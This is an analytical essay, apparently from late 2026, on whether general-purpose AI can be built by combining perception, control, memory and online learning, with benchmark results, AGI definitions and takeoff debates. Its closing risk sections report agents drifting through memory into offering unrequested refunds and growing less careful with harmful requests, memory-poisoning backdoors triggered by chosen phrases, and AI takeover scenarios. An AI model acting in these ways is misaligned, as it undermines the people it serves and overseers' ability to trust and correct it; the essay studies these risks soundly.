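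The researchers then built a simulated flat in which time keeps running while the model thinks. When asked to cook an egg, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it turned the burner off about 90 seconds late and the egg charred. In another run, it opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, moved on to carrying fruit, and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It also held the refrigerator open while standing where the door blocked its free arm, and when it let go to reach inside, the door swung shut. These are a few selected episodes with no reported success rate, but they suggest that Astra plans for the object it is handling and pays less attention to its own body and to what it has already changed in the room.

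Epoch AI argued in February that robots three to ten times slower than people could still be useful, since a robot can work 20 hours a day or do chores while nobody is home. But Astra was often far slower than that, and some tasks, such as cooking an egg, have to be done on time even if the robot has all day. Isola attributes the delays to slow thinking and limited internet speeds, and suspects they can be overcome.

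Cost is a more immediate obstacle. Toropov's successful episodes cost about $5 each and only involved moving an object into a container. On the real-robot version of RoboDojo, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens per completed task (Playground, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). Most of that money went on failed attempts. At that success rate, each attempt costs about $11.50 and takes about three minutes, so a completed task would cost around $13 if the same attempts succeeded nine times in ten.

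### How quickly the results are changing

Playground, which offers to evaluate developers' robot models, combines results from many benchmarks into a Robot Intelligence Index. The index works like a chess rating. If one policy is rated *d* points above another, its odds of outscoring the other on the same benchmark are

10^(*d*/400)

GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2051 in late November, about 800 points above π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. Its odds of outscoring π0 were therefore about 100 to 1. For two years the leader's odds doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Most of the recent rise came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points in eight days, so the five-week figure is a poor basis for the year-ahead forecast that Playground makes with it.

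The odds of outscoring a rival also don't show whether either policy can do the job. Playground has a more concrete measure, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026 and then to 43% in the next three months, which still left most tasks below the 80% threshold.

Results on the RoboLab benchmark are similar. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, runs its leaderboard, which tests each policy on 120 simulated tasks without a separate version for each task. Cai and colleagues' Astra agent scored 57.1%. By 5 December it had dropped to second place behind AMP1, another agent built on a language model, which had completed 2,579 of 3,000 attempts, or 86.0%. Some of the gap may come from better sensing, because AMP1 could use depth images and Astra could not. The best entry of any other kind scored 51.0%,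 and the widely used VLA π0.5 scored 28.0%. The best of NVIDIA's own Cosmos policies scored 36.8%.

The best dedicated policy on RoboLab had scored 42.9% in mid-October, so the top score had doubled in less than two months. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks policies in much the same order as tests on real robots do. This makes the language models' lead more believable, but AMP1 would not necessarily succeed 86% of the time in a real kitchen.

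### Does a stronger model make joining easy?

The case that it does rests on how little the testers had to change between robots. Cai and colleagues connected one model, Astra, to eight robots by describing each machine's cameras, joints and commands. For one robot, Astra wrote much of that description itself, using the manufacturer's documents and its own tests of the sensors. Helm-Burger had predicted this would happen once one of the subsystems was generally intelligent.

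An excellent harness cannot replace that intelligence. Cai and colleagues report that Zhang's team found other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of their RoboDojo trials, while Astra ranked first among the public entries. But a bad harness can prevent a strong model from using most of its abilities. Both readings are therefore right about part of the evidence, and a model's "robot score" is incomplete without a description of the harness because it depends on both.

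The strongest models may not have acquired their robot skills simply as a by-product of general ability. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with better coding scores usually controlled robots better. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and general intelligence scores did not explain the gap. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, average coding performance rose only from the 79th to the 86th percentile, while the robot rating rose by 317 points. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, though its data cannot establish this. If it is right, the network itself has learned part of the connection between language and movement, and the newest scores support training one network on everything at least as much as they support combining components that have already been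 trained.

Contact remains a problem under all of these explanations. Models that could play a melody or walk across a room kept failing at tasks involving plugs, cables, cloth and laundry. These tasks depend on small corrections in response to touch, which are hard to see in an image or describe in a note. Written help can still be useful. On one pair of dexterous hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy by itself, then succeeded in all three once a person had written it some grasping routines. However, Astra only had to choose when to use the skill that the person had supplied.

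## Whether these four parts are the right list

The component-assembly argument assumes that the list of four parts is complete and that a system with all four would count as general-purpose AI. Even a robot that could plug in any cable would not test either premise.

### Keeping a goal for months

nostalgebraist's post *autonomy*, from 2022, describes a group of abilities that any AGI should have and that models of the time lacked. An autonomous system could work for months or years on a continuous stream of experience. It would recall something it saw a year ago when that became relevant, and reinterpret it in the light of newer evidence. If it learned that a war had ended, it would act on that in every context. It would also keep the same high-level goals when someone moved it to a room that looked quite different.

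Much of this is the same as online learning, but the goals are an addition to the list. Suppose the tea robot's job is to keep a household supplied with tea for a year. It has to reorder tea before the household runs out, put the job aside when a child is ill, and resume it the next morning. None of the four parts covers keeping a goal for that long, since working memory covers only the present task.

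nostalgebraist's explanation was that nobody had trained models to do this. Developers rewarded them for reproducing a fixed collection of text or pictures, so losing track of a goal over a month cost them nothing. Autonomy might therefore need very different methods, or only some simple tricks that few people had looked for. One commenter took the optimistic view and called it "a trivial and obvious modification" to a truly intelligent system.

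Simple tricks have achieved a fair amount since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and forgot the original request, and Astra does this less often. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

Reliability over long periods is much weaker. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can work independently for 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but for 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. The article also describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened before Astra's release, so a newer model might do better.

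*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala et al., 2026) adds that agents still depend on people for their goals. This gap seems less serious. Most employees also get their goals from someone else, and they are useful because they still remember those goals months later.

### Reasoning and planning

Hassabis's list of missing abilities included reasoning and planning as well as continual learning. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* claims that language models "have made no progress" on six problems, including hierarchical planning. Hierarchical planning means dividing a task, such as making tea, into stages and the stages into movements, then revising the plan at the right level when something fails.

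That verdict is hard to defend now. Astra solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems, and nobody can do that without long chains of reasoning. Planning for a physical body is less advanced, as the charred egg and the open refrigerator showed. But reasoning is clearly necessary for general-purpose AI, and it isn't one of the four parts. Language models can do a great deal of it, so the list should include a language model as a fifth part.

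### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a different set of parts in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The central part is a world model, which predicts how the world will change if the system takes a particular action.

| LeCun's module | What it does | Closest of the four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | Perception |
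| World model | Predicts future states, given possible actions | None |
| Cost | Scores how bad a state is, now and in the longer run | None |
| Actor | Proposes actions and searches for the least costly | Robotic control |
| Short-term memory | Holds past, present and predicted states | Working memory |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to suit the task | None |

If *s*ₜ is the state at time *t*, *a*ₜ an action, *f* the world model and *C* the cost, the actor looks for the sequence of actions that makes

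Σₜ *C*(*s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

as small as possible. Before pouring, the tea robot could compare a gentle tilt of the kettle with a steep one. The world model predicts a full cup for the first and a flooded counter for the second, the cost module scores the flood as worse, and the robot chooses the gentle tilt without having spilled anything. Part of the cost is built in and never changes. The rest comes from a trained critic, which estimates the costs that lie further ahead.

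Because the world model and the critic are both trainable in this design, online learning would take place inside them rather than in a separate module. Thórisson similarly thought that learning should spread through a whole system.

LeCun thinks that predicting text is a poor way to acquire a world model, and that predicting every pixel of a video is wasteful because some details, such as exactly how steam will curl, are unpredictable. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what comes next and ignores such details. In 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. To reach a goal shown in a picture, the model compared the predicted results of possible movements. Robots controlled this way picked up and placed unfamiliar objects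 in new surroundings in 65% to 80% of attempts, although people had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to continue this research.

Language models have turned out to be better at world models than he expected, at least in small worlds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra works out the rules of unfamiliar computer games, writes them down in its own shorthand, and uses them to plan several moves ahead. When it could run code, it built a small model of each game. In a maze with moving patrols, it also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

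These games follow exact rules, unlike pouring water. Astra's difficulty predicting where a moving arm would be suggests that its model of the physical world is still crude. So LeCun is probably right that general-purpose AI has to predict the results of its actions, but there is less reason to think that it needs a separate module to do so.

### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, regards efficient learning as the essence of intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. On this view, a system that needs a million examples to learn what a child learns from three is not general, no matter how many skills it has.

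The third version, ARC-AGI-3, gives no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the baseline. With its best memory arrangement and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

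This is a large change, because ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in efficiency. But the games are small and have fixed rules and goals, and Huxiu notes that the shorthand Astra invents for one task does not carry over to the next. In a test of physical skill, no model learned to load a washing machine from five practice runs. Current systems can learn some new things from very little experience, but they are much worse at keeping what they learn.

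### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Robotic control is the likeliest of the four to be unnecessary. The case for a body starts from Brooks's point that what is worth noticing in a scene depends on what a body has to do there. A system that has never lifted a kettle also has to get its idea of weight second-hand. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds the importance of the body into a score for generality:

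*G* = 0.5 × (average of four cognitive abilities) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor ability)

The four abilities are quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system with full marks in all four but no body gets half the total marks. The paper cites evidence that the body is central to human thought, but that evidence does not explain why the body should count for half the marks.

One popular test of AGI, the Wozniak test, also requires a body, because the machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A person paralysed from the neck down would fail it, and nobody would say that she lacked general intelligence. A commenter on *autonomy* guessed that a robot might soon seem to pass the test while succeeding only 20% of the time or taking an hour to make one cup. The 2026 results are fairly close to that guess.

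The best evidence that general-purpose AI doesn't need a body comes from the mathematical work of language models, which don't have one. For more than a decade, the strongest known result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that a stronger, internal OpenAI model also produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI says Astra then formalised and verified the proof, which was still open to independent scrutiny in September 2026.

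Software is a better test of acting in the world, because a program either works or fails. Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. A model can explore a computer, change it and learn from it, which is much of what people hope a body will allow.

These systems learned from text written by people with bodies. Their success shows that a system can learn from people's physical experience instead of having its own, but not that intelligence could develop with no physical experience behind it. Robotic control looks optional for general-purpose AI in the sense of doing most cognitive work. It remains essential for nursing or plumbing, where thinking is hard to separate from working with the hands.

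### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) produced the most detailed alternative to the list of four in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities whose test scores tend to rise and fall together. They chose ten broad abilities, weighted them equally, and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people.

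| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Closest of the four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | None |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | None |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Working memory |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Online learning |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | None |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Perception |
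| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Perception |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | None |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

The last column, which is not part of the definition, helps to explain the list of four. GPT-5 earned 14 of the 40 points for abilities that correspond to one of the four parts, and 43 of the 60 points for the others. The four parts are therefore better understood as a list of what language models lacked than as a list of the components of intelligence. A system with full marks for working memory, storage, vision and hearing, and zero for everything else, would score 40%.

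Hendrycks and colleagues left robotic control out of their definition because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the human theory also has six physical or sensory abilities that they left out, including smell, touch and awareness of the body's movements. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for leaving out autonomous action and not making clear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model could therefore score 100% without ever pursuing a goal for a week.

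The scores are now badly out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November paper on coevolution still used the 2025 figures. Astra would presumably score much higher in reasoning and vision, but it has no published total.

Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, thinks the remaining work is mostly ordinary research and engineering, a view close to the component-assembly argument and presented in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). There, Khoja put the chance of a score of at least 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030, and he later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. *Continual Learning* draws the opposite lesson from the same table, because the score for memory storage stayed at zero and so gives no upward trend to extend. Zero may be too harsh a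 score, though. Later tests of learning agents found modest gains, which could be the start of a trend.

### A score of 90% with no memory

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an average score can hide a serious gap. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth still averages 90%, but if the tenth is memory storage, the system has a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

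Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets a strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. An alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(100 × 100 × … × 100 × 0)^(1/10) = 0

One missing ability now reduces the whole score to zero, but a weak one lowers it much less. If nine abilities score 100% and the tenth rises from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean jumps from 0% to 63%. If the tenth reaches 10%, the mean is 79%. By this measure, adding a crude version of a missing part raises the score far more than later improvements to it, which favors assembling a system from rough parts.

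Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, because any zero would make the geometric mean zero. GPT-5 then gets a geometric mean of 16%, but this depends on the number chosen, and one a million times smaller would give about 4%. Fourati's preferred score averages the results over a range of formulas from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

None of these formulas can show whether a system with a missing part is general, because that depends on how much of the work needs the part. Suppose 30% of cognitive work requires remembering last week's lessons. A system that can't do this but is perfect at everything else can still do 70% of cognitive work, which is most of it. If the share is 60%, the system can do only 40%, so it doesn't count as general. The arithmetic mean makes every part optional and the geometric mean makes every part essential, but jobs differ in which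 parts they need.

Other abilities can also fill in for a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", and their main example is using a huge context window instead of lasting memory. They suggest that proper long-term memory might be an additional module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show most clearly how much the arrangement of memory can matter. ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra has to select which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

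| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses, but the harness matters far more. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

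Constantin's title goes too far, though. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the standard harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in that harness raised the score by about 55 points, and moving Astra to the adapter added another 37. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two effects. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 0.5% for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

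ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That is a reasonable demand for comparing models, but a rather strict test of whether a system is general. A person playing the same games keeps her train of thought between moves and doesn't have to rebuild it from notes. The adapter restores this continuity, which people have by default, and OpenAI did not design its settings specifically for this test.

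So the general ability belongs to the assembled system, and a better memory connection can let the model use a lot of ability it already had. This supports the component-assembly argument, provided that all the abilities are connected in one system. AGI Society makes this point about the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had one model that produced the proposed proof and another that it sold to the public, and it would be a mistake to credit Astra with both sets of abilities.

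### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI more of a mission or spiritual concept. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, wrote that AGI had arrived. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

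Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* collected other objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales promised to eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Astra seems to fail that test if it includes physical tasks such as plugging in a cable, but Walsh was talking about cognitive abilities, where the answer is much less clear. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that AGI has no stable definition against which to judge the claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested that it was close or "sort of" here.

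ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had celebrated, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, offers the most charitable reading of Brockman's remark, as a guess about how people will later divide up history. Such a guess needs no test score, but nobody else has a way to check it.

The dispute is hard to settle because the definitions require different parts.

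| Definition or measure | Does it require lasting learning? | Does it require a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, for 10% of the score | No |
| ARC Prize: learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | Yes, though the test covers only learning within a game | In principle, though the test is on a screen |
| OpenAI's charter: outperform people at most economically valuable work | Only if most of that work needs it | Only if most of that work is physical |
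| *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | No | Yes, for half of the score |

Astra has no body of its own and its weights stay fixed during use, so anyone who accepts it as AGI has accepted that robotic control and the stricter kind of online learning are unnecessary. Someone who follows Hendrycks and colleagues can agree that robotic control is unnecessary, but not that this kind of learning is. A machine that has all four parts and little else is the harder case for the fourth premise of the component-assembly argument. The small Atari robot comes close to this, and it would not count as general under any definition in the table.

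## What the argument implies for catastrophic risk

A system can be dangerous without meeting any of those definitions of AGI. Software that could break into computer networks for months without supervision would be a serious threat even if it couldn't move physical objects. Researchers who study catastrophic risk worry that people will misuse such systems or lose control of them. Whether the component-assembly argument is correct affects how much warning anyone would get and how many groups could build such a system.

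If general-purpose AI only requires combining existing components, dangerous abilities could appear quickly and in many places. Many of the components are already on sale or free to download, and building software to combine them costs far less than training a large model. There may also be no discovery for other people to notice. If a discovery is still needed, the search may take years, and others have some chance of noticing when it succeeds.

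### The missing gear

A clock with one gear missing stops, however good the other gears are. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page, describes the same idea in AI, where the last part could be small and unremarkable and still cause a sudden leap. It contrasts this with a "secret sauce", a major conceptual breakthrough. Steven Byrnes expects AGI to need a learning method that nobody has found yet, so his version of the missing-part view is closer to the secret sauce.

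For example, suppose a system attempts tasks that need all four parts. Perception, control and working memory each work in 90% of attempts, but online learning works in only 5%. If failures are independent, the system succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 of its attempts, or about 3.6%. If online learning also worked in 90% of attempts, the system would succeed in about 66%, eighteen times as often, without any improvement in the other three parts.

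The jump is much smaller if something else can partly do the job of the missing part, or if many tasks don't need it.

| Situation | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Every task needs all four parts | 4% | 66% |
| Every task needs all four, but notes work as a substitute half the time | 36% | 66% |
| Only a quarter of tasks need online learning, and there is no substitute | 56% | 71% |

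Supporters of the missing-gear model often point to human evolution. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that human brains differ from those of our nearest relatives mainly in being three or four times larger. They grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. But Yudkowsky has pointed out that evolution cannot add a last gear to a machine designed around it, because every one of our ancestors had to survive with the brain it had. Human evolution is therefore evidence that small changes can have large effects, but not that an unfinished mind is useless.

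### Why unfinished systems might come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case against sudden progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the gradualist side of the debate from the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano argued that companies try to make AI useful at every stage, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful system, someone will build a slightly worse one and put it to work. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. He thought evolution was different because it never selected chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas engineers select AI for usefulness and so should get a useful AI counterpart to the chimpanzee before they get anything more powerful.

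AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) looks at the history of other technologies and measures each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Jumps equal to more than ten years of progress were rare, and AI Impacts had verified only about five.

They also considered thresholds in usefulness. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more valuable once its bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times the usual cost to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not, because the faster gun would be far more expensive.

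This only works if people know roughly where the threshold is. *Missing gear for intelligence* questions that assumption. Nobody knows how far AI is from whatever threshold humans crossed. But the component-assembly argument is about specific missing parts, and large companies are already spending heavily on memory and continual learning. The gun example therefore fits that argument better than it fits the idea of an unidentified gear.

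AI Impacts also pointed out that people can supply abilities a machine lacks, which applies directly to assembly. Computers that couldn't drive have long helped drivers navigate. This doesn't work for every ability. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that steers badly.

### Which model fits so far

Language models became useful without bodies or lasting learning. They write software and help prove theorems, while users, notes and long context windows make up for some of what they lack. This is much closer to Christiano's prediction than to the view that AI would do nothing useful until its last component was added.

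Performance on particular tasks sometimes jumps suddenly. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 jumped when its harness preserved more of its reasoning, and AutoGPT's loop became valuable once the model inside it was good enough. These jumps come at different times for different tasks, though, so overall progress can still be fairly smooth.

The best recent measure of overall progress shows that it has sped up. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's estimate that a combined score for Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. By AI Impacts' measure, each year now brings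 nearly two years of progress at the old rate, which is far short of ten years in one step.

The evidence so far favours the gradual model, but gradual progress can still be fast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, with an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. World output has not yet doubled in four years, so his original forecast about the economy remains untested, and the most dangerous period may still be ahead. Even in 2018, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (AI Impacts) argued that AI could take over the world without a jump in anything, although this seemed less likely.

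*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that gradual progress is safer, partly because time during the transition is more useful than time before it. Researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments can see what they are regulating. Much of that advantage disappears if the transition takes a few months.

### Staying safe by leaving a part out

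Building only some of the parts, such as better reasoning and memory without lasting goals, may not avoid danger, because someone else can combine them with the rest. Herd calls the hope that AI will stay cognitively incomplete "wishful thinking". A commenter on *Real AGI* objected that people who plan to build "components A and B, but not C or D" tend to ignore the groups working on B and C, or on A and D. The nearly finished system can also help with the remaining work, so stopping just short of danger is risky.

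Herd's biggest fear was proliferation, meaning many AGIs arriving at around the same time. A reader replied that the cost of computing and electricity would limit AGI to three or four large companies, and asked why Herd was withholding his idea for better memory if he expected others to build it soon anyway. Herd agreed that withholding it might gain only a few months, but thought publishing would make the race closer and so increase the number of AGIs.

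Who is right about proliferation depends on what kind of part is missing. If the missing part is a better memory file or set of tools, anyone who can use a strong model might add it. The robot experiments of 2026 showed how much a few people can achieve this way. If adding the part requires retraining a very large network, only organisations that have the weights and enough computing power can do it, at least until someone steals or publishes the weights.

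Leaving out a component can still make a developer's own system safer. For example, an agent that forgets everything each evening would struggle to carry out a secret plan over several months. The main weakness of this approach is that it protects the whole world only if every capable group leaves out the same component.

### Keeping abilities in separate services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get general ability from AI without building a single general agent. They could instead use what he called Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. In a kitchen, one service might recognise objects, another plan movements and a third design better grips for a robot's hand. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything,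 including AI research.

Drexler argues that AI services can be safe because they don't need to have long-term goals or to learn while in use. A service can plan a robot's grip without having any goal beyond that task. Developers can still make it very skilled by training its replacement separately and testing it before release. People can also have one service criticise another's plans, and keep the important decisions for themselves.

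The usual reply is that agents combining these abilities are more useful, so people will build them anyway. Gwern Branwen argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), because a system that acts for itself is faster than one that waits for a person and can choose what to learn from. Results with robots support him on the value of connecting systems closely, since Astra and a movement policy did far better together when Astra checked the policy's proposals.

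But that gain came within single, short tasks, and Drexler's scheme allows parts to work closely together for the length of a task. It rules out only an agent that carries its own goals and memories from one task to the next without limits. Employers will want an assistant that does this, so that they don't have to keep explaining the same preferences. Separation is therefore likely to reduce usefulness most where it would most improve safety.

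A world with many specialised services also contains most of the parts of a general agent. If Herd is right that a language model can easily connect these parts, the services will stay separate only as long as their owners control who can combine them.

### When a tested system keeps learning

Developers usually test a model before release, often with an empty memory. But an agent's behaviour depends on its memory as well as its weights, and the memory changes with use. Suppose the tea robot passes a test by asking permission before it turns on the stove. Over its first two months in use, it notes that its owner dislikes interruptions and that the owner praised it for having breakfast ready. Both notes are reasonable, but together they could lead it to use the stove without asking, even though its weights are the same as when it was tested.

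In a 2025 essay, *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd argued that an agent that can remember how to solve a problem can also remember new conclusions about its goals or which instructions it should follow. Those conclusions could change its alignment, meaning how well its goals and behaviour match what people intend. Herd still expects developers to add lasting memory, because a worker who can't learn anything new is of limited use.

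Experiments have found milder versions of the problem. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve through their own experience. In one example, a customer-service agent learned that refunds had earned good ratings and began offering them to customers who hadn't asked. They also found that agents could become less careful about harmful requests as they accumulated memories.

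An attacker can cause such changes on purpose. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted false records in agents' memories and knowledge stores. By altering less than 0.1% of the records, they produced the behaviour they wanted more than 80% of the time on average when a request contained a chosen trigger. Performance on ordinary requests fell by about 1% at most, so a routine check would probably have missed the change.

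A small chance of harmful change can add up over a long period of use. If each week of experience has a 0.5% chance of teaching an agent something dangerous, and the weeks are independent, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.995⁵², or about 23%. A thorough test on the first day would not reveal this risk.

When an agent's memory consists of written notes, people can at least read them, delete a bad one or restore an earlier version. They can also freeze the notes before testing, as Cai and colleagues did with Astra's robot instructions, although the agent then stops learning. Herd is relatively hopeful about agents built around language models because much of their reasoning takes place in ordinary language that people can monitor. Online learning that changes a network's weights lacks most of these advantages. Nobody can read a million small weight changes and see which one made the network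 less honest, so developers would have to keep repeating their tests while it is in use.

Testing can also miss dangers in a model that doesn't keep learning, because someone may later connect it to better parts. For example, the language models that nearly always failed when moving a robot arm directly did far better when supervising a trained policy. An evaluator who had seen only the direct test would have badly underestimated them. Evaluators could make the same mistake with a model that is later connected to software for hacking or laboratory work. They should therefore test a model with the best tools and controllers they can find, and test it again when better ones appear. They can't try every combination, so some uncertainty will remain.

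### Whether AI could find the missing part

If online learning does need a discovery, AI systems might make it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all its human ones than employ the world's best human team without AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

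Their main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the group's most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of this by November was less than 4%. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and 凤凰网 notes that the public version of its report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

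Lifland and colleagues' forecasting record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But if METR's guess is right, the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of that scenario.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. A system could be superhuman at improving AI and still lack the data it needs to master other work. He also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of that computing power would alone make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

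Tadepalli also questions how much AI helps each researcher. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would sacrifice to keep using the newest models instead of an older one, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times, enough to speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

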